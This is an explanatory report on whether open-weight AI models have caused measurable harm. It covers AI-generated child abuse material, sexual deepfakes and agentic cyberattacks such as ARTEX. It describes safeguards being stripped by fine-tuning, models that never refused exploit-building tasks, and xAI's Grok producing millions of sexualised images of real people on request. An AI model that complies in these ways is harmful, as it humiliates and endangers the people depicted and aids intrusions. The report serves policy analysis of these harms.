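# Have open-weight AI models caused significant harm so far?

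## What would show that open weights caused significant harm?

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds to any input. Anyone with enough computing power can download the weights, run the model and alter it. Meta's Llama models, the Stable Diffusion image generators and the language models of the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot are all released this way. Other developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, keep the weights of their leading models private and sell access instead. Researchers, companies and governments have argued for several years over whether open release causes harm that would not otherwise have happened. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but much of it is about what would count as proof.

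### Open and closed models, hosted and local use

Most of the models in dispute are foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks, such as writing, coding or making images. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) call such a model open if its weights are widely available, even if the developer keeps the training data and code private or forbids certain uses in the licence. Everything else counts as closed. They admit that this division is "reductive, but useful", since a developer may also release a model in stages or only to vetted researchers. Such limits are hard to enforce, and Kapoor and colleagues cite the March 2023 release of Meta's first LLaMA model, which was meant for researchers, as an example.

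Where the model runs also matters. In hosted use, it runs on a provider's servers, and the provider can monitor customers and cut them off. Closed models normally work this way, and so do open models hosted by companies such as Together and Amazon. In local use, the model runs on the user's own machine, and no provider sees how it is used. Hospitals and banks value that privacy, but it also means that misuse leaves little evidence.

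OpenAI told the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) that it had disrupted state-linked hackers who were using ChatGPT, and that its control over a closed model had helped. The NTIA describes the episode in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report for the US president. Known cases of AI misuse probably lean towards closed models because their developers have this control, so a short list of cases involving open models is less reassuring than it looks. The NTIA drew a different inference, that attackers may choose closed models even when open ones are available.

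A developer cannot undo a release. It can ask a distribution site such as Hugging Face to take the files down, but people who have already downloaded them can keep and share their copies. The company Mistral published its Mixtral 8x7b model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. In 2024 the NTIA noted one practical limit, that large models tend to run in commercial data centres, where a legal demand is more likely to reach them. That limit may be weakening, since Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion parameters (individual weights) that runs on Apple desktop computers.

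Research has also shown that users can remove an open model's safeguards, the training and filters meant to make it refuse harmful requests. They do this by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data. Removing safeguards makes misuse possible but is not itself a harm. Users also get around closed models' safeguards, although the NTIA judged that providers of closed models have countermeasures that do not work reliably for models whose weights are public.

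### What advocates and critics claim

Advocates of open release rarely claim that it carries no danger. In a comment to the NTIA, Meta (2024) accepted that hostile states and other malicious groups would probably use open weights, that a well-resourced developer could remove guardrails, that Meta could not patch a released model like ordinary software, and that some models should perhaps stay closed. It had held back Audiobox, a voice generator, over worries about impersonation. Meta defended open release by comparing it with the alternatives, arguing that criminals already have other tools, that thieves and insiders can leak closed models, that the safeguards on closed models also fail, and that outsiders who can inspect a model find faults that a company's own staff would miss. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, made a similar argument to the agency, saying that restrictions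 would do little to reduce the risk and would slow innovation.

Meta's worked example was phishing, the fraudulent email that tricks people into giving up a password or installing malicious code. Meta argued that such emails are much older than language models, that criminals do not need a model to write them, and that the damage comes only when somebody acts on one. These points are true, but they do not establish Meta's conclusion, because a tool that lets one offender write persuasively to ten thousand people may add victims even if he could have written any single email himself. The NTIA, which had read Meta's comment, thought instead that phishing and similar deception might be where open weights gave attackers the most extra help in the near term.

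Meta has since gone back and forth on releasing open weights. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, grew more guarded about it in July 2025 (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*). In April 2026 the company launched Muse Spark as a closed model, which Bloomberg described as a change of course (*Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group*, 2026). By August it had released a small open model, Muse Glimmer (ABC News, *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model*, 2026), together with an essay by Zuckerberg (Meta, *The Future is for Everyone*). According to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer*, he now holds that broad access to powerful systems helps with cybersecurity, while biological risks call for governments and other institutions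 to coordinate. Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open in October. These are strategic decisions by a company with products to sell, so they are poor evidence for or against harm from open weights.

Critics' first concern is that developers lose control of a model when they publish it (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anyone with the necessary computing power can then use it however they like, including for cyberattacks (Webster, 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*). *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (Hall) argues that the popularity of Chinese open models shows the limits of any safety policy that relies on developers' safeguards. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in November that the risks are increasing as Chinese models become more capable, and that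 ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how those models behave.

Most of this is about what could happen or is becoming more likely. Meta's argument was about how much open models add to dangers that people already face. Both can be right, because a risk can grow even while little additional harm has been documented.

### Four tests

Four conditions must hold to show that open weights caused significant harm. Somebody must have documented the harm, and evidence must tie it to an open model. The harm must be significant. It must also be marginal, meaning that it would not have happened, or would have been smaller, without open weights.

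Harm is documented if there is a victim, a loss, a court case, or a count by an organization whose methods others can check. A laboratory demonstration that a model could help a criminal does not meet this test, and neither does a forecast.

Harm is hard to attribute to an open model. According to the NTIA, the fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift that spread across the internet in early 2024 came from a closed image generator, though they could easily have been blamed on an open one. The agency also wrote that Meta's Llama 2 "may have helped" attackers obtain employees' login details, which doesn't establish that it did. Kapoor and colleagues had the same difficulty with dark web tools advertised as automating the search for software flaws, because nobody could tell whether the tools used an open model. Good evidence would be a copy of the model on a seized computer, an offender's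 own account, or records from a company that hosted the model. Even ordinary use can be difficult to trace. The House Homeland Security Committee found that Chinese open-weight models have already spread widely through the American economy and that much of the use is hard to track.

Whether a harm is marginal depends on what open models are compared with. Stanford HAI (2024), a comment to the NTIA from scholars at the university, defines marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase risk relative to closed models or to older technologies such as search engines. In an invented example, offenders commit 100 crimes of some kind in a year and use an open model in 60 of them, but in 45 of those 60 they would have succeeded with another tool. The marginal harm is the other 15 crimes, which would not have happened without the open model. A critic who cites all 60 is counting use, including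 the 45 crimes that an advocate could rightly say would have happened anyway.

In real cases, investigators can sometimes count the 60, but nobody can observe the 45, because that figure depends on what offenders would have done without the model. Counting crimes can also miss part of the harm. If each of the 45 offenders hurt three people with the model and would have hurt only two without it, the marginal total should include 45 additional victims, even though these offenders committed no additional crimes.

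The NTIA's test is stricter than Stanford HAI's. The agency counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater with open weights than with closed ones, and greater with large foundation models than with smaller models or other technology. When the policy under discussion was a restriction on new releases, the risk also had to exceed that of models already in circulation. That last condition makes sense for a government deciding about the next release, since a ban cannot undo earlier ones, but it would mislead anyone trying to add up past harm. If each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every release looks acceptable on its own, though the total harm may still be large. The agency partly recognized this problem and warned that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another.

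The two sides differ most over the word "significant". It can mean harm to many individuals, such as thousands of people each humiliated or robbed, without any single major event. It can also mean a catastrophe, such as an epidemic or the loss of a power grid. The October 2023 executive order that commissioned the NTIA's report focused mainly on catastrophic risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, powerful cyberattacks, and AI that evades human control. Someone who says that open models have done no significant harm may mean only that they have not caused a disaster, in which case figures on abuse imagery don't rebut the claim. Meta's comment used a third meaning. When asked which risk was the most severe, the company named the possibility that the United States would restrict open models while other countries did not. Widespread individual harm and catastrophe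 are both significant, but the question needs a separate answer for each.

### Measuring marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues proposed a six-step procedure for assessing marginal risk, adapted from threat modelling in computer security. The analyst first identifies who might misuse the model, with what resources and how. The second and third steps are to assess the risk and the defences that exist without open models. The fourth is to look for evidence that open models add to that risk. A language model that gives accurate information about a dangerous pathogen adds little risk if the same information is already on the internet, and a spam filter may stop a fraudulent email whether a person or a machine wrote it. The fifth step is to ask how easily defenders could adapt to any new risk, and the sixth is to state the assumptions and uncertainties.

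They worked through two cases in full, one from cybersecurity and one from image abuse.

| Step | Automated discovery of software flaws | Sexual images of real people without their consent |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Lone hackers, small groups or states look for weaknesses to exploit | Individuals and online groups target people they know and public figures |
| Existing risk | Attackers have long had automated tools, some of them free, and need only one flaw | Photo editors and earlier AI tools already served this purpose; users of one Telegram bot made over 100,000 images |
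| Existing defences | Firms layer their security, scan their own software and pay outsiders who report flaws | Platforms can remove images, but the software had already spread too widely to contain |
| Evidence of marginal risk | The authors knew of no successful malicious use of an open model | Open models made such images far easier for non-experts to produce, with several real incidents and clear harm |
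| Ease of new defences | Defenders can use the same models | Nobody can withdraw the general models; authorities can act against specialised versions and distribution |
| Assumptions | Defenders keep better access to good tools, and the balance between attack and defence does not shift sharply | People will go on misusing models already released, whatever safeguards later ones have |
| Verdict in February 2024 | Low | Considerable |

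The paper that advocates cite for the idea of marginal risk (Meta cited it in its comment to the NTIA) also found that open models were doing real, additional harm in one of the two cases it examined. That finding carries some weight because the paper's 25 authors included people from Meta, Hugging Face, GitHub and Mozilla, which have a stake in openness. The same affiliations are a reason for some caution about the paper's low rating of the cybersecurity risk. That rating covered only the search for software flaws, and the authors said that the writing of malicious software needed its own analysis. The rating also depended on an assumption that the balance between attackers and defenders would not change dramatically as models improved, and the automated attacks of 2026 cast some doubt on that assumption.

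They then graded seven earlier studies of misuse, one each on phishing, cybersecurity, disinformation, biological weapons, voice-cloning scams, intimate images and child sexual abuse material. Six of the seven left out or only partly completed at least one step. They warned against reading this as a refutation of the studies. An incomplete study may be right in everything it reports, but it cannot show on its own that open models made society less safe than it would otherwise have been. The grading also helps explain why experts disagreed so sharply, since the studies had covered different steps and made different assumptions.

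The authors note that the procedure covers only known kinds of misuse and gives no way to weigh harms against the benefits of open release. A finding of considerable marginal risk therefore does not by itself mean that a developer should have kept a model closed.

### The NTIA's finding of 2024

The NTIA published its report in July 2024, after receiving 332 responses to a public consultation. The agency concluded that the evidence was insufficient to establish either that restrictions on open weights were warranted or that they would never be appropriate. It recommended against restrictions at that time and proposed that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds fixed in advance, and act if a threshold was crossed. It declined to judge whether open models posed more marginal risks than benefits overall. The report did not conclude that open models were harmless, though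 people have since cited it as an official clearance.

The NTIA's conclusion applied only to "dual-use foundation models", a term from the executive order. To qualify, a model must have at least tens of billions of parameters, work across a wide range of contexts, and perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. In practice, the agency treated 10 billion parameters as the minimum. Common image generators were far smaller. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 860 million parameters, and the NTIA noted that no open text-to-image model at the time exceeded 10 billion. The best-documented harm therefore came from models outside the definition.

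The agency discussed that harm anyway, in much firmer language than it used elsewhere. It said people were already using open models to produce AI CSAM (child sexual abuse material made wholly or partly with AI) and sexual images of adults without their consent. It judged that open models increased the marginal risk compared with both closed models and older technology, because of the volume and speed of production. It feared that the volume of material would overwhelm the police and platforms' safety teams. It also used the models that make this material to show how a badly drawn restriction could fail, since a rule covering only models with at least 10 billion parameters would not apply to them.

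Anyone who quotes only the headline finding of the NTIA's report leaves out its judgement that open image models were making a serious problem worse. The two findings are consistent because they concern different models. The NTIA was considering mostly possible harms from large language models, whereas small image models had already harmed people.

The report's conclusions also reflect the models available at the time. In July 2024 the agency wrote that no existing model, open or closed, gave more help with weapons of mass destruction than open sources on the internet did, and that American open models were less powerful than proprietary ones. It expected open models to match the abilities of leading closed ones within months or years. It proposed that the government measure this gap, which it called the "policymaking runway", because a restriction works best before a given ability appears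 in an open model. The agency acknowledged a weakness in its advice, since evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might arrive only after a dangerous model was already public and could not be recalled. But it also argued that a ban would cut off much of the research that produces such evidence. Advocates and critics still disagree about which of these two problems is worse.

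## What harm has been done with open image and video models?

In July 2024, the NTIA judged that open image models were already contributing to sexual abuse. AI-generated videos of sexual abuse were still crude and easy to recognise then, but they are now realistic and common. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British hotline legally permitted to search for and assess child sexual abuse material, has tracked the change since early 2023.

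### AI-made abuse material in 2025

Internet Watch Foundation analysts identified 8,029 AI-generated images and videos of realistic child sexual abuse in 2025, according to the foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026). That was 14% more than in 2024, according to its statement *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). The number of AI videos rose from 13 to 3,443. Analysts placed 65% of the 2025 AI videos in Category A, the most severe category in UK law, compared with 43% of criminal videos made without AI.

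These figures cover only what analysts found, which is part of what offenders made. AI CSAM is still a "relatively small" proportion of the material the hotline handles. According to the hotline's annual data page, the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, the counts also depend on where analysts search and what the public reports. The page gives a total of 15,036 items for 2024 and 2025, which leaves about 7,000 for 2024, nearly all of them still images. The 2025 total includes only about 4,600 still images, so stills fell by roughly a third while videos rose sharply. Analysts think offenders may have switched from stills to video, but a change in where analysts looked could produce the same pattern. The severity comparison also applies only to video. Of the AI still images assessed over the two years, the largest group (47%) fell into the least severe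 category.

Other gaps in the data make the counts too low, so they are better read as a minimum than as an estimate of how much exists. Analysts log an item as AI-generated only when its source or metadata indicates this, so some convincing fakes are probably counted as ordinary material. They also cannot see what people keep on their own machines or exchange over encrypted networks.

### What ties the material to open models

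The Internet Watch Foundation writes that open systems "remain the tool of choice for offenders generating AI CSAM". It bases this on what its analysts see and read in offenders' forums, and it doesn't divide the 8,029 items by model. When several open video models came out in 2025, its analysts saw offenders adopt them immediately. The Foundation says only that this "may also have contributed" to the rise, and it keeps no record of the shift its analysts describe. The analysts' experience and the timing are good evidence that open models matter here, but they don't show what percentage of the material was made with them.

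Customised models are firmer evidence, because their circulation shows that offenders are using open models, even if nobody can say how many images have come from each file. They are small add-on files that adapt an open model and run offline, which defeats monitoring. In December 2025 analysts found 202 of them on a single dark web forum, including some made to reproduce the likenesses of identified abuse victims, child actors and young influencers. The hotline had already reported in 2024 that one offender was sharing models of 128 victims, and its analysts believe the same person is still active.

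Court papers in a Wisconsin case name the open model allegedly used. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Man Arrested for Producing, Distributing, and Possessing AI-Generated Images of Minors*, a press release from May 2024, reports allegations that Steven Anderegg used Stable Diffusion to make thousands of images and sent some to a 15-year-old boy. According to the appeal court's opinion, published in LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), the government alleges that he ran the model on his own laptop with added components. The prosecution relies on his seized devices and on messages in which he allegedly told the boy how he had made the pictures. These are still allegations, but few other cases have evidence linking images so directly to a specific model.

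Investigators learned of Anderegg because Instagram reported the messages, so he might have gone undetected if he had kept the images to himself. In August 2026 the appeals court upheld the dismissal of the possession charge. The government conceded that the images depicted no actual child, and the judges held that Supreme Court precedent protects possessing such material at home, even when it is obscene. He still faces charges of producing the images, distributing them and transferring them to a minor.

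### Who is harmed

Many AI images do depict real children. Offenders use ordinary photographs of children who have never been abused, including pictures their families posted online. The IWF cites a study by UNICEF, the child-protection network ECPAT and INTERPOL, in which at least 1.2 million children across 11 countries said that someone had turned their pictures into sexual deepfakes within the past year. That figure covers manipulated images in general, so it indicates the scale of the harm but not how much open models contributed. In Britain, 21% of children's reports to Report Remove, a service that helps under-18s get sexual images of themselves taken down, involved altered material. Some of those reports came from girls whom extortionists were threatening with fake nudes.

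Known victims suffer again when offenders put them into new scenes. Analysts have found free customised models trained on imagery of the abuse of a woman they call Olivia. A trusted person abused her between the ages of three and eight, and she is now in her twenties. This links open models directly to the harm, and their training data is a further link. A researcher found links to abuse images in LAION-5B, a public dataset used to train early versions of Stable Diffusion, according to *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025).

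Psychologists have long documented the harm that circulating abuse images does to survivors. In a 2017 Canadian survey, nearly 70% said they constantly feared being recognised by someone who had seen the pictures. Ó Ciardha and colleagues say it is not yet clear whether synthetic versions cause a distinct kind of trauma, but they consider it almost certain that these harms persist when offenders alter and multiply existing images.

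Investigators have to work out whether the child in a picture is real and in danger. This has become so hard that the hotline's analysts can sometimes tell an image is synthetic only because they know the victim and know that the event never happened. Time spent on synthetic images leaves less time to help children who need rescuing. The problem is well documented, but the published accounts don't measure the delay or count the rescues it has affected.

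The claim that AI CSAM leads people to abuse children in person has weaker support. The Internet Watch Foundation says that the material increases the risk of contact offending, and a deputy director of Britain's National Crime Agency says that it "fuels and escalates offending". The foundation's main evidence is two anonymous surveys by a Finnish charity, Protect Children. In the larger one, from 2021, 37% of 5,171 respondents said that they had sought contact with a child after viewing abuse material. The respondents were users of abuse material in general, surveyed before today's image generators existed. Their answers also cannot show whether viewing the material caused them to seek contact or whether people already inclined to offend were the ones who viewed it.

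Ó Ciardha and colleagues say more cautiously that AI material "may" serve as a gateway. They also mention population studies in which wider access to pornography, including abuse material, coincided with lower rates of sexual offending, but note that such natural experiments are hard to interpret. Some philosophers have suggested that wholly fictional material could prevent abuse by giving people another outlet. Ó Ciardha and colleagues reject this as a defence of AI CSAM, because the material often depicts real children and because people use it privately, in communities that may encourage them. They leave open whether a carefully controlled form of synthetic material, distinct from AI CSAM, could help someone avoid offending. The effect of AI CSAM on contact offending is therefore unsettled, but the material harms the children it depicts either way.

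### Deepfakes of adults and nudify apps

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, examined two large model-sharing sites and counted almost 35,000 downloadable models built to depict real people. People downloaded these models nearly 15 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Of about 2,000 that the researchers labelled by hand, 96% depicted women. Some of the people depicted had small public profiles, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

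This was a count of models, and nobody knows how many images people made with them. On the site that hosted most of them, uploaders had tagged only about 14% as "sexy" and well under 1% as nude or explicit, though the site banned sexual depictions of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to avoid those tags. Uploads jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released Flux, a more capable open image model, and by December 44% of the Flux add-ons on the site were for depicting real people. New releases seem to have added to the problem even though older open models were already widely available.

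Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, collected 24,105 sexual deepfakes that users had posted on one board of the anonymous forum 4chan over 41 days in early 2026. Using commercial detection software, they attributed 42.4% of the fully synthetic images to the Stable Diffusion family and another 15.3% to Flux, while 66.5% of the videos appeared to come from Wan, an open video model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They accepted the software's top-ranked match for each image, which is weaker evidence than a file on a seized computer. Even with a large error rate, though, open models would account for much of what people posted there. The board attracts hobbyists who make images at other users' request, so its mix of tools may not be typical.

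Much less is known about nudify apps, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. They typically produce real photographs that have been partly altered, and the detection software works poorly on these, so Cui and colleagues did not try to attribute the 2,363 images of that kind in their collection. They note that an adapted version of Stable Diffusion can make such images, so open models are a plausible basis for many of the apps. But that doesn't establish which models the apps actually use, and customers see only a website or a chatbot.

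The victims of these services are still well documented. In Spain in 2023, 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward after boys they knew had made or circulated fake nudes of them. In South Korea the following year, Telegram networks spread thousands of sexual deepfakes of people from more than 200 schools and universities, and more than 80% of those arrested were teenagers. The Internet Watch Foundation describes both cases without naming a model behind the images, so they are evidence of serious harm from AI, but not yet of harm from open-weight models.

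### Older tools and closed services

Recent convictions show that people still use older methods to fake sexual images. In June 2026 a federal jury in Springfield convicted a man who had used an AI image website and ordinary photo-editing software (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026). In Britain, Hugh Nelson used a commercial 3D program with an AI function to turn everyday photographs of real children into abuse imagery, which he sold. According to prosecutors and police, neither man depended on a downloaded model.

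But open image models have widened the range of possible victims. Earlier face-swapping tools took considerable skill, and their users mostly targeted famous women. In the 4chan collection, 55.8% of the items depicted people who were not celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier research. Some of that difference comes from the choice of site, because the best-known forum in the earlier studies allowed only celebrity targets. A shift toward private individuals is still believable, since a tool that needs only one photograph can be used against a classmate or a colleague. Cui and colleagues also found that requests on the board for images of private individuals outnumbered requests for celebrities by almost three to one.

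Closed services have also produced sexualised images of real people on a large scale, which complicates the case against open weights. At the end of December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted the results publicly. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a *New York Times* investigation, found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, and conservatively estimated that at least 1.8 million were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a broader definition and estimated about three million sexualised images, including some 23,000 of children. It extrapolated the figure for children from 101 pictures in a random sample of 20,000.

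By comparison, one of the largest deepfake forums hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. The forum's videos were pornographic, while many of Grok's pictures showed people in swimwear or underwear. Still, Grok, a closed model with weak safeguards, was used to humiliate people on a scale that no one has documented for an open model over so short a time. Keeping a model's weights private does not prevent abuse if the company that holds them allows it.

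The company that runs a closed service can at least stop its misuse. On 8 January X restricted image generation by Grok's public account to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. The following week it barred requests for real people in revealing clothes, although Conger and colleagues noted that Grok's separate app and website still let users make sexual content in private. This control also depends on the company's willingness to use it. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit material still on the platform. Nobody has even this control over open models. Of the customised sexual models that 4chan users shared through one archive, 63% had been deleted by their original host at least once, and all of those could still be downloaded.

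People who make AI CSAM would also find a closed service a poor substitute. The Internet Watch Foundation found that some dark web forums ban members who try to use cloud services such as Grok, because the provider might identify them. In January 2026, however, one offender posted 16 images that he or she claimed to have made with Grok. Three were criminal under UK law, though the foundation could not verify the claim. Without open models, many of these offenders would probably have kept using the large supply of non-AI abuse material they already had, as an advocate of open release could point out. But that supply did not include new scenes of Olivia, or abuse images of children whose only connection to the offender was a photograph.

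## What part have open-weight models played in cyberattacks?

The first AI products that criminals sold to hackers were chatbots. WormGPT appeared on criminal forums in 2023. Its seller promised that it would write fraudulent emails and malicious code on request, and said that it ran on GPT-J, an open model from the research group EleutherAI. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks traced two later products called WormGPT to Mistral's open model, Mixtral, and xAI's closed model, Grok, so sellers were evidently willing to use either kind. Cato identified no victims in that analysis. Hackers have since moved on from chatbots that give advice to agents that carry out much of an attack themselves.

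### How far open models trail closed ones

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first comparison of open and closed models' hacking skills in July 2026. The paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, found that the best open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

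The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. The seven-month figure comes from longer attacks on simulated computer networks. In one, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse. AISI gives the simulations less weight because it has fewer of them. They also have no active defenders, so they cannot show how any of these models would perform against a well-protected company.

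The models differed more in price than in skill. A simulated attack that used 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) cost about $85 with either Anthropic model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Real attacks can use far more tokens. *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) reports that AI agents in one intrusion took in about 1.4 billion tokens for planning alone. Based on AISI's figures, that many tokens would cost very roughly $1,200 with Opus and $17 with V4-Pro. The difference matters to anyone who attacks hundreds of targets and expects most attempts to fail.

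AISI did not predict how soon open models would match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models whose hacking skills had jumped in April. Z.ai's next open model, GLM-5.3, came closer. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, it scored 84.5% on a test of finding known software flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but trailed both on a test of turning flaws into working attacks. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to strengthen safeguards, but acknowledged it could not control what people did with the model afterwards.

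Its predecessor, GLM-5.2, had patchy safeguards. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded the model and ran it on its own servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, but never refused any of ten tasks that involved building working attacks. Security testers do such work legitimately, so a developer cannot simply block all of it. CAISI left the model's built-in safeguards in place, so it treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

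### A hacker who relied on DeepSeek

Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined a hacker's entire workspace in 2026 after the hacker's AI agent accidentally exposed it to the internet. The hacker, based in Zhuhai, China, had connected DeepSeek to Hermes Agent, software that lets a model plan and carry out a chain of actions. In a session on 7 May, DeepSeek chose which products to attack, looked for exposed systems and tried to break into them. Unit 42 recovered no instructions from the hacker after the first.

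All of these attempts failed because of how the targets had set up their systems. Unit 42 said the AI failed only narrowly and estimated that it had done hundreds of hours of target research in minutes. The same hacker's manual attacks took data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 systems. The true total may be higher, since the hacker had deleted a list of other targets. Because the confirmed harm came from the manual attacks, the case is not evidence that an open model breached anyone.

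This case bears directly on marginal risk, because the hacker had also set up closed models. The hacker used Anthropic's coding program, Claude Code, only to test connections, but may have used OpenAI's equivalent, Codex, for more. Codex had access to folders where the hacker developed attacks, and Unit 42 saw a correlation between those folders and the successful campaigns, but no record of the conversations survived. OpenAI confirmed that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its rules, and that it had disabled an account it believes the hacker used. Unit 42 concluded that such controls "likely" led the hacker to choose DeepSeek as the most permissive option.

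That conclusion is plausible, but price or habit could also explain the choice, since the hacker already used DeepSeek to sort news about software flaws. The hacker used DeepSeek through the company's online service, so DeepSeek could have refused the requests or closed the account, as OpenAI did. The hacker's immediate advantage was DeepSeek's leniency. Open weights would have become decisive if DeepSeek had cut the hacker off, because the hacker could have run the same model elsewhere.

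### ARTEX and its victims

A Chinese security engineer published an agentic framework called ARTEX on GitHub in July 2026. He said it was for authorised penetration testing, in which an organisation lets someone attack its systems to find weak points. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), issued on 13 November, reports that hackers were using it against real targets by August. ARTEX directs a group of AI agents through most stages of an intrusion. Some attackers went from picking a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours.

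The developer withdrew the code on 8 October, but copies still circulate and there is a commercial version. By early November researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet, some of which may belong to legitimate testers.

The clearest harm to individuals was in South Korea, where the FBI says attackers took the personal information of about 67,000 people from financial institutions. Most of them were affected by breaches reported by Shinhan Bank (25,000 people) and Yegaram Savings Bank (40,000 people) (Coker, *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*, 2026). At least nine banks disclosed attacks or were named as targets in local reports (AsiaOne, *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used AI tools in South Korean bank hacks*, 2026). The security company CrowdStrike traced a campaign against several institutions to servers used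 by one hacker, who had looked for places to sell the data. It judged with moderate confidence that the hacker spoke Chinese and wanted money. The hacker's identity and the full extent of the thefts were still unconfirmed in October (The Korea Times, *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks*, 2026).

The FBI also links ARTEX to an attack on customers of a cloud backup service run by ConnectWise, an American software company. The intruders could reach more than 2,250 downstream customer accounts, though they may have stolen from far fewer. Microsoft blamed Chinese state-backed hackers, according to *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026).

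Espionage groups have used ARTEX elsewhere too. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes a China-linked group that targeted more than 200 organisations in 11 days from 17 October. According to Cornelißen's *ARTEX* (2026), CrowdStrike confirmed intruders' activity inside only nine organisations, while at least 12 others faced attempts to obtain login details. The victims included the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries, but no government or victim had publicly confirmed the findings when Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) appeared. The group has been active since 2021, and CrowdStrike thinks it adopted ARTEX to gain more access in less time. The group would have gone on spying without AI, so the harm AI added would be the extra intrusions.

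The European Commission confirmed on 19 November that it had detected an "AI-generated cyber campaign" on 22 October, but did not name the AI tool. POLITICO reported that the EU's cybersecurity service had identified it as ARTEX. The attack disrupted payroll, medical reimbursements and other staff services for more than ten days, according to *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026). Some of that disruption may have occurred because the Commission took several services offline to protect them. The Commission had found no evidence of a broad breach of staff data, and its investigation was still open.

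US officials told the *New York Times* that hackers tied to China had most likely used ARTEX to breach systems used by the CIA. Some officials and experts thought the same of breaches at the FBI's National Crime Information Center and the Agriculture Department. Constantin (2026) reported in *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* on 6 December that it was still unclear how serious the breaches were. The day before, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) had described ARTEX as an example of a wider shift towards automated attacks.

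### Which models the attackers used

ARTEX has no language model of its own. Users can connect it to closed models such as Claude and GPT or to open-weight models such as DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi. News reports often call ARTEX "open-source AI", but that describes the framework's code and does not establish that an open-weight model was used in an attack. Axios reported that researchers found "open-source AI agents" in an attack on Taiwan's government, but that phrase does not establish that the agents used an open-weight model either.

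The best evidence comes from ARTEX systems under attackers' control. Chinese models were the most common on the systems investigators examined, and DeepSeek's Flash models dominated. The FBI attributes this to their ability, low cost and lack of visible guardrails on work presented as penetration testing. Investigators could examine only the systems they found, so more careful attackers may use other models. The evidence about individual attacks is much weaker.

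| Case | Framework | Model named | Where the model ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhuhai hacker | Hermes Agent | DeepSeek | DeepSeek's own service |
| South Korean financial firms | ARTEX | Mainly DeepSeek v4.1-flash, with GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 | Unknown |
| Vapor Panda | ARTEX | DeepSeek and an unnamed commercial model | Unknown |
| ConnectWise | ARTEX | None | Unknown |
| European Commission | ARTEX, according to POLITICO | None | Unknown |
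| US agencies | ARTEX, according to officials | None | Unknown |

Several reports said the South Korean hacker had also used Claude. CrowdStrike found sessions of Claude Code, but that program can run other companies' models, and some of the sessions used GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6. Some of the reports may have mistaken the program for the Claude model.

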